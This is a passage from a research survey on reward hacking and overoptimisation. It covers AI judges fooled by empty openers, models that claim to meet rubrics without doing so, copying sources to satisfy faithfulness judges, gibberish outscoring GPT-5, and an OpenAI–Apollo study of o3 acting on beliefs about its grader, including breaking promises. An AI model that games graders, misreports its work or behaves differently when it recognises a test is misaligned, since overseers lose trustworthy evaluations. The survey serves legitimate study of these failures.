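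### Which flaws a model finds

Some later judges do much better, but others still fail. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven open judges on 471 maths problems with 14 kinds of empty or misleading response. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model from 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14 kinds. xVerify, a small specialised judge, accepted none of them on more than 0.4% of the problems. R1-Distill-Verifier, another specialised judge, accepted the response "Thought process:" on 61%.

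The same judge can also do well in one test and badly in another. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of Lyu and colleagues' problems but on only 24% of the MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test. The two tests used different problems and gave the judge different instructions. Even a judge with a low published rate therefore still needs to be tested with the prompt and problems that the training will use.

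A flaw in the judge affects training only if the model produces a response that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is how often the starting model gives the response, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, an opener that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. An opener that the model writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The model should learn the more common opener first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

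This prediction held up well. Of the 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the model first exploited the response with the highest exposure. The response that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, which the starting model solved in only one or two of eight attempts. Hard problems led to exploitation because the training compares responses within a group, as Flow-GRPO does for pictures. If an empty response is the only one of eight to earn a reward, training reinforces it seven times as strongly as it would if seven of the eight had earned one.

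However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty responses first. Without planting, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave such a response in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, and the runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. They planted the responses by fine-tuning, at first in about a quarter of the examples. In six later runs, they planted only two kinds of response, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which one came first. The experiments explain which flaw the model comes to exploit once it produces several, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

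Here too, accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to how well a verifier resisted exploitation. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% to 93.3%), but on hard problems, models exploited it in all three runs and exploited the earlier model in only one.

### Full answers that satisfy a checklist

A judge that rejects empty openers can still reward a full-length answer for the wrong things. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained with such a judge increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user asked for was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores.

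*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training raised a model's score for covering the required content by 5 points, but its score for appropriateness, on criteria not used in training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The trained model also wrote four times as much as before. Since the same judge gave both scores, the paper attributes the gap to what the rubric covered, which a better judge wouldn't fix. However, two judges preferred the trained model's answers in dialogue and writing tasks.

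*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a weak judge from a weak rubric by regrading the same answers on the same criteria with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A criterion counts as met only if all three agree. A gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's points to errors in judging. If the panel's rubric score is also high but judges working without the rubric rate the answer worse overall, the rubric is missing something. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, because its members match human graders only about as well as human graders match one another.

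### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Reward models usually score an answer without comparing it to a reference answer. The openers that fooled AI judges could plausibly begin an answer, but in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for text that no reader would mistake for one. Their main target, a Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models recognise good answers.

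In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a language model answers an ordinary request, and a fixed token substitution turns the answer into meaningless text. The reward model scores that text, and the language model trains by reinforcement learning on those scores alone. They tried two kinds of substitution and repeated the experiment on a second reward model, built on Qwen.

| Text | Average score, Llama version | Average score, Qwen version |
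|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, substitution A | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, substitution B | 43.78 | 14.81 |

With substitution B, all 800 pieces of gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same request on the Llama version. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages, including "BrowserAnimationModule", scored 43.75. The average gap was about 26 points. Taken literally, the standard formula for turning score gaps into preferences would give absurd odds of more than 200 billion to one that people prefer the gibberish.

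The reward model gives most gibberish a low score, but the search found particular patterns that it scores far too highly. Being unlike the model's training text isn't enough to earn a high score, since none of the random tokens beat GPT-5's answer on the Llama version. Scrambling isn't enough either, because text from substitution B averaged −18.15 before training.

A random baseline can't show whether ordinary chatbot training would reach these patterns. Such training seems unlikely to, because a chatbot starts from fluent text and training often includes a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues switched off. They also set out to fool the scorer, so these are adversarial examples rather than reward hacking. But the results show that a reward model can rank first on ordinary answers and still make enormous errors elsewhere.

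The high scores depended on nearly the whole text. When Zhang and colleagues truncated responses from substitution A, even the first 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7, while the full 2,048 scored above 30. They suggest that the scores depend on length. But truncating a response also changes how it ends, so the last 256 tokens may have contained something that the reward model scores highly regardless of length.

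### Copying the source instead of answering

Many question-answering systems retrieve relevant passages and then have a language model answer from them. Developers want the answer to be faithful, meaning that the passages support it. An AI judge can check this without a reference answer. A response that copies a passage word for word is perfectly faithful, even if it doesn't answer the question.

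Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, used reinforcement learning to train models for this task. The reward came from easily computed measures of wording, such as overlap between the answer and the passages, rather than from an AI judge. These measures were a proxy for the judge's criteria, and the judge was itself a proxy for answer quality.

The models learned to copy, and their average accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21 after it, counting only answers that a model stated itself. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74. Copying lowered accuracy when it replaced the answer. When a model answered first and then copied, the copied text was unnecessary but left the answer intact. Some models repeated the question between tags, which didn't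 reduce accuracy either.

According to Nagori, a judge of faithfulness would rate the copied text highly. The experiment shows that text optimised for word overlap can also exploit a judge that played no part in the training. It leaves open whether training on the judge's ratings would lead to the same amount of copying.

The judge's average can also mislead because it leaves out answers that the judge failed to score and doesn't show how many are missing. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used score of this kind, returned no result for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained model on the same questions.

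A penalty for bad formatting, a common fix, made the copying worse. Nagori compared combinations of this penalty and a cleaning step over six matched sets of runs. The penalty pushed the copy rate to 0.99, against 0.27 with cleaning alone. The penalty saturates, meaning it stops growing beyond a certain point, after which worse formatting no longer lowers the model's reward. This may partly explain the increase, but a copied passage can also be well formatted.

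The problem extends beyond overlap in wording. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on a faithfulness reward, and the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8% while answers shrank from 74 words to 14. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model refused to answer more than twice as often, and its answers became shorter and emptier. With a direct penalty on copying, it declined most questions. An answer with almost no content is easy to support from the source, so the model still had other shortcuts when copying was blocked.

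### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

Most of these exploits come from blind search. The captioner didn't need to know what CLIP was, because training made high-scoring captions more common. A capable language model may also form beliefs about how someone will grade its work and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. OpenAI published the research in July 2026 with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

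In one example, a model from late in a training run was asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the input described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. This description of the grader was enough for the model to work out which answer would score better, without trying odd and even numbers thousands of times.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may habitually skip difficult software tests because this once earned rewards, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeker may do exactly what its developers want, as long as it believes the grader rewards this. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that when the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a model behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. To tell them apart,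 the researchers had to set up cases where the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

They did this by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewarded one style of Python code, list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership preferred another, for-loops. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

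$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $f$ is one of the two styles, $G$ is what the grader prefers and $D$ is what the opposing authority prefers. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Without the conflict, a model told only that graders like list comprehensions might infer that users like them too. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicts with the user's or with an invented EU law.

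The researchers applied the test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early in training.

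As a check, the team measured models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to reward-hack. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the grader gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. It raised the gap much less in Kimi K2.5, which also seemed to have learned the hacking less thoroughly. So learning to hack can make a model more responsive to the grader in general, although gpt-oss-120b was somewhat responsive before this training.

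Reward-seeking is harder for a developer to catch than a blind exploit. Any competent second judge will give a low score to a model that has learned to write "Solution", but a reward-seeker might do well even on a held-out measure if it recognises the test and guesses what the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues also warn that punishing bad behaviour may only change the model's beliefs about what earns rewards.

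It is unclear how common this is. The o3 results come from a capabilities-focused run without safety training, so they don't describe the model OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

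## How the gap between score and goal grows with optimisation

A search that picks outputs by score also picks errors. Write an output's score $S$ as its value on the intended goal, $G$, plus an error, $E$:

$$S=G+E$$

An output can score highly because it is good, because the scorer's error raises its score, or both. In a large batch, both usually contribute to the top score, so that score overstates how good the output is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid tends to exceed what the item is worth. The overstatement grows as the search tries more outputs.

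That argument doesn't show that the goal falls. Suppose $G$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 samples by score has an expected score of about 3.55 and an expected goal value of about 1.77. With 10,000 samples, the figures are 5.45 and 2.72. The gap widens from 1.77 to 2.72, but the outputs also improve. The errors still make selection less effective, since choosing directly by the goal would give an expected goal value of 2.51 with only 100 samples.

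Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule behind the even split. For independent normal distributions with an average of 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the errors have three times the variance of the goal, an output's true value is on average a quarter of its score. This fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher score means a better output on average.

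If the scorer's error is independent of the goal value, best-of-n does at least as well on average as picking an output at random, whatever the error's distribution. An output with a higher goal value needs less error to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to win. This guarantee is weaker than the one for normal distributions, since the gain can shrink to almost nothing.

### Rare errors that are very large

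Suppose one output in 1,000, chosen at random, also contains an exploit that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its quality. The table gives the expected values for the winning output, with and without the exploit.

| Samples | Score, no exploit | Goal, no exploit | Goal, with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
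| 3,000 | 5.01 | 2.51 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

If one output in 1,000 has the exploit, a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. A batch of 3,000 contains three on average, and the winner is the best of those few, however good the other outputs are. A batch of a million contains about 1,000, so the search can again choose a good one among them.

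*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors have no upper limit, the effect of selecting for higher scores depends on how rare large errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the errors are independent of the goal and sufficiently heavy-tailed, then as the score threshold rises, the outputs that pass it approach the same average quality as outputs before selection, because almost all of them pass through one enormous error. If the errors are light-tailed, as normal errors are, the goal keeps rising without limit, provided that it has no maximum.

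A KL penalty doesn't rule out the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such an error in one of every 1,000 outputs raises the average score by about 1 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. A policy that produces an error above a million in one of every million outputs raises the score by a similar amount, at a divergence of 0.00003. In both cases the other outputs are unchanged, so performance on the goal hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed, producing one above 1,000 in every 1,000 outputs would require a KL divergence of about 500.

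Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open text reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. A search for high-scoring token strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write this string that using it for 1% of outputs would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by only about 0.02.

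This is decent evidence that ordinary samples from those models don't contain huge errors. It is weaker evidence about what a longer search could find, because a sample of random tokens also showed no sign of the gibberish that later outscored GPT-5.

CLIP similarity can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can still be large enough to determine which image scores higher in every comparison. For example, the meaningless image made to match ten painting titles scored higher on each title than the painting it belonged to.

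*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies. In the example with the exploit, going from 100 samples to 3,000 is harmful, but the result is still better than a random pick. Best-of-n can do worse than a random pick only if the errors depend on the goal.

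### Errors that depend on the output

A scorer learns from ordinary outputs, but optimisation can produce outputs outside that range. Suppose an answer that is $L$ hundred words long has value $L-L^2/4$, which peaks at 200 words. A scorer trained on answers of 50 to 150 words has learned the straight line $0.25+0.5L$, which is within about 0.06 of the true value in that range. Even with no random error in the scores, a search for high scores keeps making answers longer. At 400 words, the score is 2.25 and the true value is 0, lower than that of the shortest answers in the training data.

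Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an example, and mention seeing optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The score and the goal can also conflict within the familiar range. When a generator learned to fill its pictures with huge, readable letters, the letters covered things that people wanted to see. As a simple model, let lettering take up a share $x$ of the picture, let the score be $\sqrt{x}$, and let the goal be $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1-x}$, because people also value the rest of the picture. If $x$ starts at 0.2, the goal rises from 1.34 to 1.41 at $x=0.5$, then falls to 1.00 when letters fill the picture. Early optimisation helps because the picture starts with too little lettering, but the score keeps rising after $x=0.5$, so further optimisation lowers the goal.

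Dependence between error and goal can stop optimisation from improving the goal, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, so the goal can't keep rising. They suspect that such dependence explains why optimisation lowers the goal in experiments. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they allow that OpenAI's, which produced the best-known results of this kind, may have had heavier tails.

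### The four variants of Goodhart's law

The usual statement of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on noise, as in the argument from $S=G+E$. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Independent heavy-tailed errors also belong in this category, although their effect is much worse than the usual discount.

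Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The assumed relationship may have been too simple from the start, as with answer length, or the relationship may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit and no longer predicts wind damage in a storm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change is sharp. Gao and colleagues also include rewards that omit relevant features in this category, which would cover the conflict over lettering.

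Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation changes a measure without changing the quality that normally goes with it. For example, writing the word "bicycle" in a picture raises its CLIP similarity to that word without adding a bicycle.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. The standard example, which may not be true, is that people in colonial India began to breed cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. An image generator that learns to write a number above some turtles isn't a good example, because gradient updates are enough to explain it. A language model that works out what its grader rewards and acts on that is a much better one. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their measurements might not extrapolate to models capable of them.

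The categories overlap, and one search can run into several. They are most useful for deciding what to check. For instance, scoring ordinary outputs more accurately reduces regressional errors but may not stop a word written in a picture from raising its score.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Measuring how the goal changes under optimisation takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as the better one. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each smaller model and used the gold model's score as the measure of the goal.

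In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

Gao and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method and each reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the goal improves at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. They relate the shortfall in $a$ to regressional Goodhart and think extremal Goodhart mostly accounts for $b$.

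For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the curve peaks at $d=a/2b=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The gain in the goal is 0.90 at 10 samples, 1.18 at 100, 1.25 at the peak and 1.16 at 60,000. Going from 100 samples to 60,000 therefore takes 600 times as much computation and gives a slightly worse result.

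Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n, both when the gold score rose and when it fell. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead, the two methods' curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

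Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so performance on the goal peaked later and at a higher level. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the optimised language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak.

The curves are averages and can hide erratic results on individual questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that the small model scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

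The team chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the gold model is also a proxy, so the curves don't show any difference between its scores and people's judgements.

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the goal by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

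### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the scorer. In their model, goal values are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all possible answers relevant. No policy within a KL divergence $K$ of the start can then raise the average goal by more than

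$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ explains why the curves start out roughly proportional to $d$. For the best of 100 samples with $\sigma=1$, it gives an upper limit of 2.69, compared with 2.51 from choosing by the goal itself and 1.77 from choosing by a noisy score. The part with $M$ means that moving further from the starting model brings no further gain once it has used all the information in the comparisons.

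The experiment resembled the one from 2022, but used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion. The team trained each scorer on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score reached as the number of answers increased. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks.

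A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain for that scorer. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better. The larger scorers favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ more clearly. Returns diminish quickly under either curve. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow in line with $\ln(pM)$ and warn that a larger allowance risks overoptimisation. In their mathematical model, however, further optimisation eventually stops improving the true reward but doesn't lower it, because the proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. The true reward would fall only if the scorer were wrong in a way the model excludes.

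### Curves from image generators

There are few comparable measurements for pictures. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator on CLIP similarity alone and tracked three held-out scorers. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well a picture matches its text, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table shows the change in scores from the original generator.

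| Scorer | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, CLIP similarity rose with almost no loss in the preference scores. In the last 100 steps, it gained less than one percentage point while HPS lost more than three. These percentages aren't comparable between scorers, but HPS fell by 0.007 points, which is more than the largest gap between the seven ways of editing pictures for human preference that Zhou and colleagues compared. Their average HPSv2 scores all lay within 0.006 of one another.

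Whether this was overoptimisation depends on the goal. Someone who cares only about matching the text could argue that it wasn't, because ICT was still rising at step 400, but someone who wants pictures that people like would have stopped around step 200.

A similar conflict appeared when Zhou and colleagues' picture editor, FASTER, optimised ImageReward. At the largest reward weight, ImageReward levelled off with more steps while the three held-out scores fell, but at moderate weights more steps could help without lasting harm. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of optimisation pressure.

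Since $S=G+E$, when the score stays flat while the goal falls, the error must be growing as fast as the goal is falling. The optimiser is then replacing quality with error without raising the score. This assumes that the three held-out scores track the goal, and there was only one run per setting.

Neither experiment reports KL divergence, so it is unclear whether the formulas for text apply to them. Sudden failures, such as the collapse after about 1,200 steps of training on HPS, don't seem to follow a smooth curve and may have another cause.

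### Predicting the turning point

The formulas describe a peak well once someone has measured part of the curve, but a small error in $b$ moves the predicted peak a long way. With $a=1$, best-of-n peaks at about 150 samples if $b=0.25$ and at about 180,000 if $b=0.15$. The curve is flat near its peak, which limits the loss from stopping at the wrong point. If the true value of $b$ is 0.2, stopping at 150 samples loses only 4% of the best possible gain, and continuing to 180,000 loses 11%. A bad estimate does much more harm when the goal drops suddenly, as in the example with the exploit.

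A scorer's average accuracy isn't enough to predict the turning point either. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in a constructed worst case, the loss from best-of-n grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ times the scorer's root-mean-square error. This average can hide a very large error on a rare output. If it is 0.1, an output that appears once in 10,000 samples could have an error as large as 10, because $10^2/10{,}000=0.1^2$. Best-of-10,000 has a good chance of finding that output. Most scorers' errors won't be this concentrated, but average accuracy can't rule it out.

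Khalaf and colleagues claim that the goal can follow only four curves under best-of-n and related methods: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. They state this as a theorem for any bounded true reward. This is too strong, because the goal in the example with the exploit rises, falls and rises again, and would still do so if capped at some large value. The claim does hold if the average goal changes direction at most once as the score increases.

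Even then, the theorem doesn't show where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the best number of samples. A developer must therefore first have outputs judged against the goal itself, and the answer depends on which outputs are in the set. A set of 100 outputs probably won't include an exploit that occurs in one output in 1,000.

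## Ways to make a frozen scorer safer as a reward

Because nobody can reliably predict when optimisation will start to do harm, developers also try to make the score harder to exploit. They can change how they calculate it, combine it with other scores, restrict the search, or retrain the scorer. These remedies usually lower the reward achieved or require more computation, and each leaves some errors in place.

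### Comparing a picture's scores across similar prompts

A picture of two deer may have a high CLIP similarity to "three deer" simply because it shows deer. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, introduced TextNorm, which also scores the picture against similar prompts with different meanings, such as "two deer" and "four deer". For a prompt $x_0$, a picture $y$ and contrasting prompts $x_1$ to $x_m$, the new score is

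$$r^X(x_0,y)=\frac{\exp(r(x_0,y)/\tau)}{\exp(r(x_0,y)/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(r(x_j,y)/\tau)}$$

Here $r$ is the original scorer, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much small gaps between scores count. With $\tau$ = 0.01, a picture that scores 0.30 with the prompt "three deer", 0.29 with "two deer" and 0.28 with "four deer" gets a reward of 0.67. A picture that scores 0.29, 0.25 and 0.24 with the same captions gets a higher reward, 0.98, even though it is less similar to the prompt.

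TextNorm would also catch some manipulated pictures. The meaningless image that matches ten painting titles has a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 with each. If the other nine titles were the contrasting prompts, its TextNorm score would be at most 0.23 for any title, while every real painting would score at least 0.99 for its own. But a search that optimized the TextNorm score itself could raise one similarity while lowering the other nine. TextNorm also doesn't take into account how high the similarity is, so a picture with a similarity of 0.10 to the prompt and 0.05 to each of two contrasting prompts scores 0.99.

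To test TextNorm, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2, with 550 prompts and 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures for each prompt. Three annotators labelled each picture good or bad, mainly by whether it matched its prompt, and the majority vote set the final label. The table gives the chance that a good picture scored higher than a bad one for the same prompt. Random scores would give 0.5.

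| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm in this table combines PickScore and ImageReward, and adding the second scorer helped more than using contrasting prompts. PickScore alone averaged 0.764 over the whole benchmark. Contrasting prompts written by a language model raised the average to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Using random prompts instead of contrasting ones lowered it to 0.641. Kim and colleagues also tuned TextNorm's settings lightly on the benchmark itself, which favours TextNorm a little.

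Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts. When the model learned by imitating its own highest-scoring pictures, people judged that training with TextNorm gave the better match to the prompt about twice as often as they favoured training with the scorers it replaced. Picture quality was similar. Under reinforcement learning, TextNorm's lead on matching grew but picture quality fell, so a more accurate score for one property can still let training damage another. They suspect that quality fell because the annotators whose labels they used for tuning had mostly judged how well pictures matched their prompts.

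### Scoring by a list of written rules

Kao and colleagues, whose HPSv3-trained generator added an unwanted person to a picture of a chef's hat, replace the single preference score with about 20 written rules. They start from 256 pairs of pictures with a record of which one people preferred. Gemini 3 Flash explains each choice and turns its explanations into general rules. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks the pictures against each rule, and a regression gives more weight to rules that predict people's choices and drops those that add little. Over ten rounds, Gemini writes new rules for pairs that the current list gets wrong. The final score for picture $y$ and prompt $x$ is

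$$s(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,P(\text{yes}\mid r_j,x,y)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of rule $r_j$ and $P$ is the probability that Qwen answers "yes" when asked whether the picture satisfies the rule.

The team used this score, AutoRubric-T2I, to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning. The table gives results on two tests of how well pictures follow prompts. AutoRule, an earlier method, also extracts rules but weights them equally. Both sets of rules came from HPSv3's preference data.

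| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training on HPSv3 lowered the generator's UniGenBench++ score, while training on rules raised it. AutoRule accounts for most of that difference, so asking a vision-language model many separate questions seems to matter more on this benchmark than choosing the rules carefully. On TIIF, the choice of rules mattered more. In a human study with 30 annotators and 20 prompts, annotators picked the AutoRubric-T2I image from a set of four 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

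Kao and colleagues estimate that scoring a picture with the rules takes over 3,000 times as much computation as with a CLIP-based scorer. Each picture needs 20 calls to the judge, so a run with 40,000 pictures needs 800,000. The rules also predict choices in HPSv3's own test data less accurately than HPSv3 does (63.9% against 74.0%), though they do better on a newer benchmark from another source (62.5% against 59.4%). A generator can still exploit Qwen's mistakes or qualities that no rule mentions. But a developer can read the rules and see which ones the generator is satisfying, which a single score doesn't show.

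### When a second scorer helps

Averaging several scorers cancels errors only if the scorers make different ones. If $k$ scorers have errors with variance 1 and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

If each scorer's error has variance 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging four scorers reduces the error variance to 0.25. If the goal also has variance 1, an output's expected value on the goal is then 80% of its average score, compared with 50% for a single scorer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, four scorers reach only 54%, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 56%. Shared errors matter even more under optimisation, because the outputs with the highest average score are often those that all the scorers overrate.

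Kim and colleagues' ensemble can also subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. This helps against an exploit that fools one scorer but not the other. When both are equally wrong, the variance and the penalty are zero.

Hong and colleagues found that neither HPS nor the object detector Grounding DINO reliably penalises distorted objects or duplicated limbs. So they built ArtifactReward, a scorer for those defects, from about 200 labelled pictures.

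ArtifactReward is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an optimised prompt. The original prompt was a question about whether the picture had any unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search rewrote it by showing a language model the pictures that were misjudged with the current wording. The resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". On the 202 pairs of clean and damaged pictures, ArtifactReward scored the clean one higher in 161 (80%). ImageReward, the best existing scorer in the comparison, did so in 68%.

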